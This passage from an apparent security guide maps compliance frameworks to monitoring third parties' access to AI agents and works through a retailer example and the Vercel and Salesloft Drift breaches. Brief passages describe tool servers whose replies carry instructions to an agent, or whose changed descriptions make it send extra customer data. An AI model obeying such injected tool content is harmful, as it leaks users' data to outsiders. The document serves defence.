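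Software supply-chain frameworks have begun to include AI models, mostly as products to inspect. In P-SSCRM, a framework for software supply-chain risk, *P.4.5 Regular third-party compliance* calls for regular checks that outside components, including AI models, meet their contracts and have their known flaws fixed. It also calls for scans that show whether anyone still maintains a component. These checks could reveal a serious flaw in a tool server's code, but they would not detect that a well-maintained server had received 40,000 customer records.

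NIST also plans overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of AI system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed use cases, including single agents and groups of agents. As of its 20 October 2026 update, the project had released a concept paper and one annotated outline. The outline, a discussion draft (NIST, 2026), covers predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. Such systems raise fewer third-party access problems than agents that call outside tools. For now, operators that need agent-specific controls have to adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue themselves.

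### ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, makes a similar division in its annex of controls. Controls 5.19 to 5.23 cover managing supplier risks, writing security into supplier agreements, securing the technology supply chain, reviewing suppliers' services, and using and leaving cloud services. Logging and monitoring appear separately, in controls 8.15 and 8.16.

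Under control 5.22, the organisation monitors a supplier's security practices and service delivery, while under control 8.16 it monitors networks, systems and applications for anomalous behaviour. A supplier's token falls under 8.16 when someone uses it to access one of those systems, although the control does not mention suppliers. The 2022 edition introduced 8.16, so a company that still works from its older documents may have a mature process for monitoring suppliers and a much newer one for detecting anomalies.

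The retailer could meet 5.22 with a yearly meeting and an up-to-date certificate from the service, and 8.16 by watching its network for malware. Both are sensible interpretations, but neither would reveal the Sunday night reads. To catch them, the retailer has to count the customer database among the applications it monitors and include a supplier's read volume in its baseline of normal behaviour there.

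In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The CC6 criteria cover access. Under CC6.2, a company registers and authorises users before giving them credentials, and removes the credentials when the authorisation ends. CC6.2 expressly includes external users, but only those whose access the company administers. CC7.2 covers monitoring systems for anomalies, and CC9.2 covers assessing and managing risks from vendors and business partners.

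CC6.2 and CC7.2 together come reasonably close to E009 for a contractor with a login. They fit a tool server less well, because the agent can call a server that holds no credential from the company. CC9.2 may apply if the company treats the server's maintainer as a vendor, though a free server may come with no agreement to manage.

Some practitioners already stretch these criteria to cover agents. *How to Audit AI Agent Tool Calls*, a blog post, connects CC6.2 to a record of the policy that allowed or refused each tool call. It also applies CC8.1, on managing changes, to tool descriptions that change after approval, and recommends that the system detect the change, log it, and then block the tool or require fresh approval. This is good advice, but CC8.1 is a general criterion about a company's changes to its own infrastructure, data, software and procedures, so an auditor could reasonably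 decide that it doesn't cover text edited on a supplier's server.

### Industry rules that require monitoring

The clearest rule on outsiders' access comes from PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment card data. Requirement 8.2.7 in version 4.0.1 covers accounts that third parties use to access, support or maintain a company's systems remotely. The company must enable these accounts only for as long as necessary, disable them when they are not in use, and monitor their use for unexpected activity. Version 2.0, from 2010, already required companies to monitor vendors' remote access accounts while they were in use.

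PCI DSS also covers suppliers. Under requirement 12.8, a company must list its service providers and check each one's compliance at least every 12 months. A company that follows both requirements reviews the provider at least once a year and monitors its account whenever the account is active. If the retailer's tickets contained card numbers and the service had a remote account in that environment, 40,000 reads instead of 300 would be hard to describe as expected activity. The rule on disabling idle accounts would help less because the service needs access at all hours.

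Power companies have comparable rules, which began as supply-chain policy. In 2016, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued Order No. 829, which directed the body that writes the grid's reliability standards to address supply-chain risk. One of the order's four objectives was vendors' remote access. The Commission was concerned that someone could steal a vendor's credentials and get in without the power company noticing, or that an attack on a trusted vendor could spread through an unmonitored connection. The Commission approved the resulting standards in 2018 in Order No. 850.

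CIP-005-7, one of the CIP cyber security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires power companies to have a way to determine which vendor remote access sessions are active and a way to disable them. The rule covers the more important control systems, and it includes "system-to-system" access, in which one machine connects to another without a person. NERC therefore treated software as a possible third party years before MCP existed.

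CIP-005-7 is stronger than AIUC-1's requirement E009 on stopping access, because E009 has no step for cutting off a third party. It is weaker on monitoring behaviour, because a power company can be able to list and end active vendor sessions without examining what the vendor does in them. CIP-003-9, which took effect in April 2026, extends vendor access rules to less critical systems and adds a method for detecting malicious communications over vendor connections. That method should detect known signs of an attack, but perhaps not a vendor who copies too many files with ordinary commands.

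US banking regulators once had a broader statement than either. In 2015, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, which brings those regulators together, published a self-assessment tool for banks. Under one of its statements, D3.DC.An.B.4, banks monitor what third parties do in critical systems for anything unusual or unauthorised. Powerpipe's *Benchmark*, a set of automated checks for companies that use Amazon's cloud, preserves the statement. It was at the tool's baseline level, the lowest of five, so regulators treated this monitoring as a minimum for banks, whereas AIUC-1 made it optional for agents in 2026.

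The Council retired the tool on 31 August 2025 and pointed banks to alternatives, including CSF 2.0 and the CRI Profile, a version of the CSF adapted for the financial industry. One statement in the profile requires defined roles and procedures for managing the risk of third-party access. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *PR.AA-05.04* matches this statement to ways of attacking accounts, and the Center's comments suggest blocking logins from non-compliant devices or unexpected network addresses.

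The other statement requires a bank to monitor its third-party relationships in proportion to their risk. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *EX.MM-01.01* pairs this requirement with an attack it protects against, one made through a trusted partner, and describes the defence as managing the partner's accounts and permissions. So even a provision about third-party relationships depends on access management to counter a real method of attack.

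EU law mostly treats supply-chain security and access management separately. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires a register of contracts with technology providers. For important functions, contracts must give the firm a right to monitor the provider's performance. A separate article requires firms to be able to monitor user activity and detect anomalies. NIS2, a directive for critical sectors, also lists supply-chain security and access control as separate measures. A firm would be wise to combine the two, but neither law's main text has a direct equivalent of PCI DSS 8.2.7.

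### Whether older frameworks cover run-time behaviour

One argument for new agent standards is that older frameworks assess organisations, while agents require checks while the system runs. CraftedTrust similarly argues that "approval cannot stop at a static vendor questionnaire" because tool servers and agents can appear dynamically.

SR-6, CC9.2, control 5.22 and most of the CSF's supply-chain outcomes concern a supplier's practices and risks, and a company can usually satisfy them with documents. AI-specific guidance is similar. In its steps for companies that buy AI services, the Cloud Security Alliance directs auditors to check whether reviews or outside assessments led to updates in the company's assurance policies within the past 12 months. A supplier could misuse its access for most of that time without changing the result of this check.

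The argument is wrong as a general description of established frameworks. PCI DSS requires companies to watch third parties' accounts for unexpected activity, and the retired banking statement applied the same idea to every third party with access to a critical system. CIP-005-7 requires organisations to know about live sessions. DE.CM-06, AC-2(12) and SI-4 also concern activity, though they leave much of the detail to the organisation. Monitoring suppliers' behaviour probably seems new to people who have read the guidance on vendor risk but not the guidance on access.

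The argument better describes how companies test these rules. Powerpipe's benchmark for the banking statement has 13 checks on a company's cloud settings. Twelve concern logging, such as whether databases and network traffic produce logs, and the other concerns encryption. None identifies which accounts belong to third parties or looks for unusual activity. A bank could pass all 13 even if nobody read the logs, although the statement clearly specifies what to monitor. Automated checks like these are useful and easy to run, but they test only whether monitoring is possible.

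Agents change less than the argument suggests. The older run-time rules are written for a third party that connects to a company's systems through an account or remote session the company can identify. With a tool server, the agent usually makes the connection, and the server may have no account, contract or session that would count as vendor access.

### A crosswalk for E009

A crosswalk matches the parts of one standard to provisions in others. E009 itself covers recording access and, optionally, raising alerts. To work in practice, the control needs six parts: the operator must list third parties, attribute activity to them, record that activity, raise alerts, respond, and retain the evidence.

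The table compares a vendor's named login with an MCP server that a developer adds while the agent is in use. "Covered" means an existing control fits the case without much interpretation, provided the operator has adopted it.

| Part | Closest existing controls | Vendor's named login | MCP server added at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | CSF ID.AM-04, PCI DSS 12.8, DORA's register | Covered | Mostly uncovered, unless the operator blocks unknown connections |
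| Attribute | SP 800-53 AC-2 and IA-9, SOC 2 CC6.2 | Covered | Partly covered: the address is visible, the maintainer may not be |
| Record | CSF PR.PS-04, SP 800-53 AU-2 and AU-3, ISO 8.15 | Covered | Partly covered: requests and replies only |
| Alert | CSF DE.CM-06, SP 800-53 AC-2(12) and SI-4, PCI DSS 8.2.7 | Covered | Partly covered: changed tool descriptions are a gap |
| Respond | CSF RS.MA-01, SP 800-53 MA-4, CIP-005-7 | Covered | Partly covered: the operator can disconnect but may not recover data |
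| Retain evidence | SP 800-53 AU-11, PCI DSS 10.5, ISO 8.15 | Covered | Covered for the operator's logs, uncovered for the server's |

Suppose a developer at the retailer adds a free MCP server that looks up delivery dates. The agent sends it a customer's address and order number about 200 times a day. The developer found the server online, so there is no purchase order and no signed agreement.

Supplier lists generally draw on purchases and contracts, so this server will not appear on one automatically. ID.AM-04 calls for an inventory of suppliers' services, and Megas and colleagues see no need for a different method with AI. If the retailer updates its inventory every 90 days and the developer adds the server just after an update, about 18,000 requests could go out before the next update gives anyone occasion to notice, and that update will still miss the server unless someone remembers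 to mention it.

Two ordinary controls in SP 800-53 can close much of this gap. SC-7(5) blocks network traffic unless the organisation has allowed it. If the retailer applied it to the agent's outgoing traffic, the new connection would fail until someone approved the address. CM-7(5) allows only approved software to run, which covers a server that the developer downloads and runs on the company's own machine. NIST includes both controls by default for moderate- and high-impact systems. SC-7(5) is weaker where many tool servers share one hosting platform, because a rule that allows the platform's address may allow all of them.

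Attribution is harder because AC-2 and CC6.2 deal with accounts, and the delivery server has none at the retailer. The log will therefore show the agent's identity next to the server's address. IA-9 is more relevant because it requires an organisation to identify and authenticate services before communicating with them, but NIST does not include it in any baseline. For servers that agents reach over the web, CraftedTrust notes that MCP's authorisation rules call for OAuth 2.1 and HTTPS. HTTPS helps confirm that the agent reached the web address it asked for, and OAuth mainly lets the server check the caller's permission. Even with both working, the retailer might not know who maintains the server.

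The retailer can record its side of each exchange with existing controls. AU-3 covers what happened, when, where, its source and outcome, and the identities involved, and PR.PS-04 calls for logs to be available for continuous monitoring. The retailer relies on the supplier to track what happens to the addresses afterwards, and a contract can help. P-SSCRM's *G.3 Manage suppliers* includes contract terms that oblige a vendor to monitor for disclosure of information and notify the customer, but the volunteer who runs a free server has not agreed to any such terms.

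A connection to a new address is the easiest event to alert on, and SI-4 already covers unauthorised connections. Judging the traffic afterwards takes longer because the retailer has no history to show whether, for example, two hundred requests a day is normal for the tool. The server's replies are also a risk because they can carry instructions to the agent. The Cyber AI Profile suggests monitoring an AI system's inputs for hostile content under DE.CM-09, which could cover tool replies if the retailer counts them as inputs.

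Changes to tool descriptions have the weakest coverage. None of the general frameworks or industry rules discussed here expressly requires a company to compare a tool's current description with the one it approved. The blog post's reading of CC8.1 would fill this gap, as would AIUC-1's optional safeguard on changes to tool definitions. Until the agent overlays are published, an operator who relies on NIST's catalogue has to write this rule itself. For instance, it could store a fingerprint of each approved description and block the tool when the fingerprint no longer matches.

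The retailer can begin its response within minutes by removing the server from the agent's settings. CIP-005-7 is a good model for having the means to disconnect ready before an incident. RS.MA-01 then calls for carrying out the incident plan with the third parties concerned. LatticeFlow AI summarises requirement E001 of AIUC-1 as a documented plan for security and privacy breaches, with responsible owners and steps for notifying people. But the agent has already been sending 200 addresses a day to someone else's machine, and without a contract the retailer may have little power to get them deleted.

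Existing rules on retaining evidence are easy to apply here because the logs belong to the operator. AU-11 requires an organisation to set a retention period. PCI DSS requires at least 12 months of audit logs, with the latest three months available for immediate analysis. AIUC-1 treats protection against tampering as supplemental, and myctrl.tools lists write-once storage and cryptographic hashing among the usual evidence for it. This protection is meant to let investigators detect altered, missing or reordered entries.

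The retailer should also keep every version of the server's tool descriptions, which an ordinary access log may leave out. If the maintainer changed the description on day 40 so that the agent began sending phone numbers as well, an investigator could see from the request log when this started, but would need the old and new descriptions to work out why.

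## Listing every third party and every way in

An operator can only monitor access that it knows about, so it needs to start with an inventory. Most companies already have a list of suppliers, and official guidance often goes no further. NIST's guidance on generative AI, for instance, includes an action to inventory "all third-party entities with access to organizational content" and establish lists of approved providers (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GV-6.1-007*). A list of entities helps an operator identify whom to contact after an incident, but not which key to cancel. Monitoring needs one entry for each access path, because logs record keys, accounts and addresses rather than contracts.

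### The Vercel breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. In April 2026, it disclosed that an attacker had obtained some of its customers' credentials. It traced the incident to Context.ai, an AI tool that a Vercel employee used (Vercel, 2026).

In June 2025, Context.ai launched an AI office suite that anyone could sign up for. Its agents could build documents and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

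The attack began in February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The employee had been looking for ways to cheat in the game Roblox, according to researchers cited in CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*. The attacker then entered Context.ai's cloud environment and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to users of the office suite. One of these tokens gave access to the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, which holds email, files and calendars. The attacker took over that account, then the employee's account on Vercel's platform, and moved from there into an internal Vercel environment.

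In that environment, the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it runs. Developers often store API keys and database passwords in them. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read it back later, but Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that this protection was off by default. The attacker read variables that weren't marked as sensitive. Vercel described the affected customers as a limited subset. A wider review of its logs, including records of who had read environment variables, later revealed a small number of additional accounts.

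A supplier list would have missed Context.ai because Vercel had no contract with it. The lack of a contract also gave Context.ai less reason to warn Vercel. Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March and notified one customer it had identified as affected, but it learned of the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. A contract might not have produced an earlier warning, since Context.ai didn't yet know what the attacker had taken, but someone who could question the "Allow All" permissions would at least have seen the tool. Trend Micro recommends including OAuth grants alongside contracted vendors in the inventory of third-party risks.

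Vercel's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, was Google Workspace, which gives administrators a list of apps that have accessed company data. The list shows each app's ID, its number of users and the Google services it uses. An app usually appears there 24 to 48 hours after a user authorises it. Anyone at Vercel who checked the list should have seen an unfamiliar AI tool with very broad permissions, months before the attack if the employee had signed up early.

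Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log that records the user, app and permissions for each grant. New entries usually appear within hours. But the log keeps entries for only six months, and administrators cannot extend that, according to Google's *data retention and lag times*. If the employee signed up in June 2025, the entry would have disappeared by the end of December, about two months before the malware infection. The list of accessed apps should still have included the tool. An operator therefore needs to check the list for old grants and the log for new ones.

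An inventory should record each app's ID as well as its name. Vercel published the compromised app's ID at 11:04 on 19 April, about seven hours before it published details of the attack's origin. Administrators who had recorded IDs could check for the app immediately, while others first had to work out which product the ID belonged to. One security executive identified it from a deleted browser extension, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*.

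CyberScoop reports that each company put some of the blame on the other. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's settings appeared to have allowed an employee to grant such broad access. Vercel could control those settings, but not the malware on a Context.ai computer.

### What a usable entry contains

A usable entry has nine fields: the third party, the credential, the owner, the purpose, the accessible systems and data, the permitted actions, the expected pattern of use, the expiry date and the way to revoke access. The credential field holds an identifier, such as an app's ID or the last few characters of a key, and never the secret itself. The owner is a named employee who can judge whether the access is still necessary. A team mailbox is a poor substitute because no one person is responsible for answering.

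The stated purpose of a third party's access should be narrow enough to rule out some uses. "Customer support" would justify almost any use of customer data, but an investigator could compare the log with "summarise each day's new tickets".

The list needs separate fields for reach and permitted actions because a credential often allows more than the parties agreed. For example, the retailer's ticket-summarising service should read only the records behind new tickets, but its token works on every customer record. Reach also includes any other system the third party could enter with credentials it finds. According to Trend Micro, a single Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables. These can hold credentials, so access to one project may give access to several databases and payment accounts.

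The pattern of use should cover volume, hours and usual network addresses. Access ends on the expiry date unless the owner renews it. An entry for a supplier with an open-ended contract still needs an expiry date, or nobody will have a reason to review it.

The revocation field should list the exact steps, because revoking an app's token may not be enough. Trelica's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* explains that the user can grant access again after an administrator revokes the token. The administrator also has to block the app to keep it out. Changing the employee's password may not cut off access either, because OAuth tokens can survive the change.

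### The retailer's forty access paths

Twelve third parties have access to the retailer's customer-support agent, or to the data and tools connected to it, through 40 access paths. Contractors from one agency have seven paths and the help-desk software vendor has six. The inference provider and a marketplace partner whose own agent checks orders have four each. The observability service, the labelling firm, the payment processor and the parcel carrier have three each. The ticket-summarising service, a translation tool and a security testing firm have two each, and the free delivery-date server has one.

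Together, the retailer's systems log 2 million events a day, or about 23 a second. An event is a recorded action, such as a login, a file read or a tool call. Calls to the model and the traces of those calls make up 1.8 million of these events. Here are six of the 40 entries, with job titles in place of the owners' names.

| Third party | Credential | Owner and purpose | Reach and permitted actions | Expected use | Expiry | How to revoke |
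|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | API key for the live model | Agent platform lead: run the model | Prompts and outputs; may process them, may not train on them | 900,000 calls a day from the retailer's servers | 28 February 2027 | Delete the key in the provider's console |
| Ticket-summarising service | Read-only database token | Support manager: summarise new tickets | All customer records; may read those behind new tickets | 300 records a day | 30 June 2027 | Cancel the token in the database |
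| Labelling firm | Cloud role | Data lead: mark sample conversations | One storage area; may read | 2,000 files each Monday | 31 January 2027 | Remove the firm's account from the role |
| Help-desk vendor | OAuth grant, recorded by app ID | Head of support: turn emails into tickets | Support mailbox; may read and send | 4,000 emails a day | 31 March 2027 | Block the app and revoke its token |
| Delivery-date server | None; web address in the agent's settings | Developer who added it: look up delivery dates | Receives addresses and order numbers; may return text to the agent | 200 requests a day | 15 January 2027 | Delete the setting and block the address |
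| Contractor | Named login | Product manager: edit the agent's instructions | Prompt files and test system; may edit, may not release | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | 26 February 2027 | Disable the account and end open sessions |

The expected use has to be specific to each path. On a normal day, the ticket-summarising service's 300 reads are 0.015% of all events. When it read 40,000 records on a Sunday night, the day's total rose by only about 2%. Anyone watching a chart of overall traffic would probably have taken that for a busy evening, but the jump is obvious when compared with the expected use in the service's own entry.

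### Where to find the paths

No single source reveals all 40 paths. The last column below shows how many new ones the retailer finds if it works down the table.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | New paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Suppliers, contracts, renewal dates | Free tools, trials, customers, every credential | 0 |
| OAuth grants in the identity provider | Apps that users have connected, with their permissions | Keys, and grants made in other services | 6 |
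| Cloud roles and storage policies | Outside accounts that can enter the cloud or read stored files | Data that the operator sends out | 6 |
| API-key lists | Keys, their creation dates and often their last use | Who is using each key | 11 |
| MCP registries and agent configurations | Tool servers that agents can call | Settings on laptops, and services behind each server | 4 |
| Single sign-on records | People who log in through the company's central login | Local accounts and most software | 10 |
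| Network and gateway logs | Connections that nobody listed | Traffic between two outside services | 3 |

Procurement records identify ten of the twelve third parties. They miss the delivery-date server, which is free, and the marketplace partner, which appears in the sales team's records because it is a customer. The contracts for the other ten rarely mention credentials. Procurement is still a sensible place to start because it provides names to search for in the technical records and someone to call.

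Cloud settings are easy to overlook because they can let a supplier read data without logging in to the company's ordinary applications. In the Fireworks AI incident of October 2026, for example, the supplier had access to a cloud environment that Uber had built for it and to a storage area that the software company Cursor had opened with a key, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026). Cloud policies often identify outsiders only by account number, so the retailer has to ask each supplier which numbers are its own.

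A complete list of API keys doesn't show whether any have been stolen. Attackers used a stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of AI credits from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026). Until someone cancelled it, the key would have looked like any other valid key on a list. The inventory records who should have each key, but the operator needs suitably designed credentials and logs to find out who is using it.

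An MCP registry is a catalogue of tool servers. If the retailer keeps its own registry of approved servers, it can compare that list with the agents' configuration files, which show the servers developers actually connected. This would reveal the delivery-date server on the first day. If agents run on developers' laptops, the retailer has to search those too.

Network logs show some access that the other sources miss, including outsiders' use of three local accounts on the retailer's own systems. The logs are much less useful for cloud services, because when an outside app uses an OAuth token to read a company's Google files, the request can go from the app's servers to Google's without crossing the company's network. A firewall log at Vercel would probably have shown little of the attacker's activity in the employee's Google account.

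### Approving connections or discovering them

An operator can allow only the connections it has approved, or let staff connect what they like and check afterwards. By default, Google Workspace lets users sign in to any third-party app, which can then request any data that an administrator hasn't restricted. *Google Common Controls*, a set of rules from CISA, the US cyber security agency, requires federal agencies to block every third-party app that an administrator hasn't configured.

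CISA warns that administrators must approve each trusted app by hand. If the retailer's staff requested five apps a week and each took 40 minutes to review, reviews would take a little over three hours a week. Delay may be a bigger problem, because someone who waits two weeks for a tool may try it with a personal account, leaving the company with no record of it.

Checking afterwards is more convenient for staff, but if the retailer read Google's list once a week, a new app could have access for nine days before anyone noticed (up to two days for the app to appear and seven until the next check). A ready-made rule such as detection.fyi's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* could cut that to hours, though an app with full access to the company's files can copy a great deal in an hour.

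There are options in between. Google lets administrators limit unapproved apps to a user's name, email address and profile picture. This setting would have blocked the "Allow All" grant at Vercel while still letting staff sign in to new tools. Microsoft's *configure user consent* recommends that users approve only apps from verified publishers. In mid-2025, Microsoft announced a stricter default for Entra ID, its identity service. An administrator must now approve third-party apps that read files and sites, unless the company had already customised its settings, according to Topedia's *Configuring a custom app consent policy in Entra ID using Microsoft Graph* (2025).

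An operator that tightens these settings also needs to review existing connections. Microsoft applies changes to user consent only to future grants, so an app that a user approved years ago keeps its access until someone revokes it. If an administrator restricts a service in Google Workspace, apps that the company hasn't marked as trusted lose their tokens and stop working. That is safer, but the retailer should check the list of apps first, or it may cut off its own help-desk software.

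The retailer should probably require approval for anything that can read customer data, company files or email, or that can send text to the agent. For apps that need only a name and an email address, checking afterwards is enough. The retailer also has to look for unlisted connections, because an approval screen won't stop an engineer from emailing an API key to a supplier.

### How inventories go wrong

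Entries lose their owners as people leave or change jobs. If 15% of the retailer's staff did so each year, about six of the 40 paths would lose their owner. The clearest sign is an owner who is no longer in the staff directory, which the retailer can check automatically every week. A less obvious sign is an owner who renews every entry within a minute and never changes anything, since that person may have inherited the list without knowing what the access is for.

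Suppliers also pass access to their own suppliers, known as fourth parties. Context.ai's office suite relied on another outside service to connect its agents to users' applications, so an inventory entry that named only Context.ai would have been incomplete. Signs of a fourth party include requests from a hosting company the supplier never mentioned, an unfamiliar name on the permission screen, and a change to the supplier's published list of subcontractors. The operator usually cannot monitor a fourth party directly, but it can add the name to the supplier's entry and search for it when news of a breach appears.

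Forgotten trials are the most likely to go unnoticed because nobody expects anything from them. SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between corporate accounts and AI software often persist long after setup. A forgotten trial typically has a single user, no contract and no recent activity. Trend Micro recommends revoking any app unused for 90 days or more.

Some forgotten access expires on its own. In a Google forum thread, *Intermittent OAuth Token Revocation Issues with Google Workspace Service Accounts*, one user traced a sudden revocation to a token that had gone unused for six months. But a tool that copies a calendar every night never reaches that limit, even if the employee stopped opening it after a week. Recent activity by the app doesn't mean that anyone still wants it, so the retailer has to ask the user.

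Access granted for a trial can also outlast the product. Context.ai closed its office suite in March 2026, after the attacker had taken the tokens. When a supplier shuts down a product, the operator should revoke its access the same day, because a stolen token may still work.

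## Making third-party activity attributable and recording it

The retailer's inventory links each credential to one third party. An investigator can rely on that link only if nobody else uses the credential. Sharing is common, partly because it takes less effort than setting up another credential.

### Why shared credentials defeat monitoring

Suppose the retailer had given its translation tool and its ticket-summarising service the same database token. The translation tool reads 6,000 customer records a day and the summarising service reads 300, so the log shows about 6,300 reads under one name. If the summarising service then reads an extra 2,000 records, its activity is nearly eight times the norm, but the token's total has risen by less than a third. Someone who notices the rise still can't tell which supplier caused it. Cancelling the token to stop the misuse would also stop the translations.

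Each third party should have a separate credential for each purpose, labelled with the matching entry in the inventory. A security testing firm should get a new key for every test, because an attacker who obtained an old key would otherwise look like a tester. Contractors from the same agency each need their own login. A reseller's key is harder to divide among its customers, so the operator can require the reseller to send an anonymous customer number with every request. The reseller could send the wrong number, but the operator can at least ask about a specific customer instead of the reseller's whole business.

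Agents need their own identities too. NIST recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The standards it names include SPIFFE, which identifies running software. When an agent starts, a SPIFFE service checks facts about it, such as its machine and software package, and issues a short-lived certificate with the agent's name. This means developers don't need to store a permanent key in a settings file.

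The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also proposes tying the identity to verifiable claims, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. A log could then show that the agent's software changed between two calls, but not that a tool's reply had given the agent new instructions, because that would leave the code and model unchanged.

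An operator also has to decide how much activity each identity should cover. If the retailer's support agent handles 50,000 conversations a day and gets a new name for each, no name has a history to compare new activity with. If the agent uses one name for all of them, it is hard to reconstruct a single conversation. The retailer should therefore record a stable name for the agent and a separate number for each conversation.

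### What different credentials reveal

| Credential | How it works | What a monitor can see | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | Works until someone cancels it | Which key made each request | Anyone with a copy looks the same |
| Short-lived token | Software fetches a new one every few minutes or hours | When and where each token was issued, and each use | A thief may also have the means to renew it |
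| Federated identity | The supplier's login system vouches for its staff or software | The person or program, if the supplier passes on the name | The supplier may present everyone under one role |
| Access only when needed | Someone approves access for a task, and it then closes | The reason, the approver and the permitted hours | It suits services that run all day poorly |

A service that renews its token every 15 minutes generates 96 token-issuance records a day. A monitor can compare the address that requested each token with the address that used it. A token copied at a random moment has an average of seven and a half minutes left before it expires.

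This protection is weaker when the supplier also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that software exchanges for new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation expects refresh tokens to matter more for agents because agents may keep working long after the user has left. Some login services replace the refresh token after each use. If someone then uses the old token again, two parties probably have copies.

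Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), another standard that NIST recommends, addresses token copying more directly. The software signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. But a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems may also be able to take or use the key.

Granting access only when it is needed works best for human users. A help-desk engineer with a standing account can log in during any of the year's 8,760 hours. If the engineer needs two hours a month, the retailer can open the account for a total of 24 hours a year, and any attempt to log in outside those hours is suspicious in itself. The retailer should grant access this way to the vendor's engineers and use short-lived tokens or federated identity for software. If a supplier supports only a long-lived key, the retailer can at least restrict the key to the supplier's network addresses.

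NIST's draft *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) also gives recommendations for US agencies and cloud providers. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies' customer databases. The sales software firm Salesloft had acquired Drift the year before. Customers typically connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections.

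The attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. From March to June 2025, they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they had both access and refresh tokens.

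The attackers used the tokens to take data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August. They were looking for more credentials, such as cloud access keys, which customers and support staff sometimes paste into support cases. On 9 August, they also used stolen tokens to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift's email feature, according to Wiz, a cloud security company.

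Salesloft disclosed a security issue on 20 August and urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens. The notice did not mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Customers learned of the theft on 26 August, when Google published a warning. Google's researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, and 22 had confirmed an impact when The Hacker News (2025) reported on the breach in September.

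Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Google revoked the affected Workspace tokens and disabled Drift's connection to it. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every service connected to Drift.

A customer's log could correctly attribute activity to Drift's token without showing that someone other than Drift was using it, even though each customer had a separate connection rather than shared credentials. To detect the misuse, customers needed other fields, such as the source address, the client software and the number of records. Google's researchers published the addresses and software names the attackers used, so customers who had recorded those details could search for them.

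According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), the attackers also deleted the query jobs they had used to extract the data, to make detection harder. Google found that this did not affect Salesforce's event logs, so customers with those logs could still find the theft. Customers who checked only the list of recent jobs could have missed it.

Salesloft stored the tokens itself, so a breach of its cloud environment was enough to expose its customers' Salesforce data. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that most customers probably saw Drift only as an approved app and didn't realise how far they were trusting Salesloft's cloud. Short-lived access tokens would have helped little while the attackers also had working refresh tokens. DPoP might have helped, but only if Salesloft had kept the signing keys out of the attackers' reach.

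### When an agent acts for someone else

The log needs to identify the firm, the agent and the person behind each request. For example, a retailer's marketplace partner might run an AI agent that checks orders for the partner's staff. If the agent logs in as a clerk, the retailer's log attributes the activity to the clerk and doesn't show that an agent was involved. If the agent logs in only as itself, the log doesn't show who asked it to check the order.

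OAuth token exchange is a standard way to do this. The agent presents the clerk's token and its own credential to a login service. The service checks both and issues a new token that names the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. If the agent passes the task to a second agent, another exchange can name the second agent as the current actor and list the first as an earlier one. The retailer can then log the whole chain, but it still relies on the partner to identify the clerk correctly.

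The log should record these names for every action rather than once per session. An agent can act for several people within one task and pass some of its permissions to other agents, as Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes. If the partner's agent checks ten orders for three clerks in one run, a single name recorded at the start would be wrong for some of the orders.

NIST's project on agent identity covers this problem but has not yet produced a finished guide. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, agents should have distinct identities that people can trace to whoever launched them. Their access should be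 minimal, temporary and revocable, and their actions should be recorded in a form they cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles.

The project now covers consumers' agents as well as companies' own. NIST's digital identity lead told a conference that most of the people NIST heard from would rather adapt existing identity standards than replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST's cyber security centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments and is taking feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans to test example systems in its lab and publish a practice guide. Operators can use the ten principles for planning, though auditors cannot yet certify systems against them.

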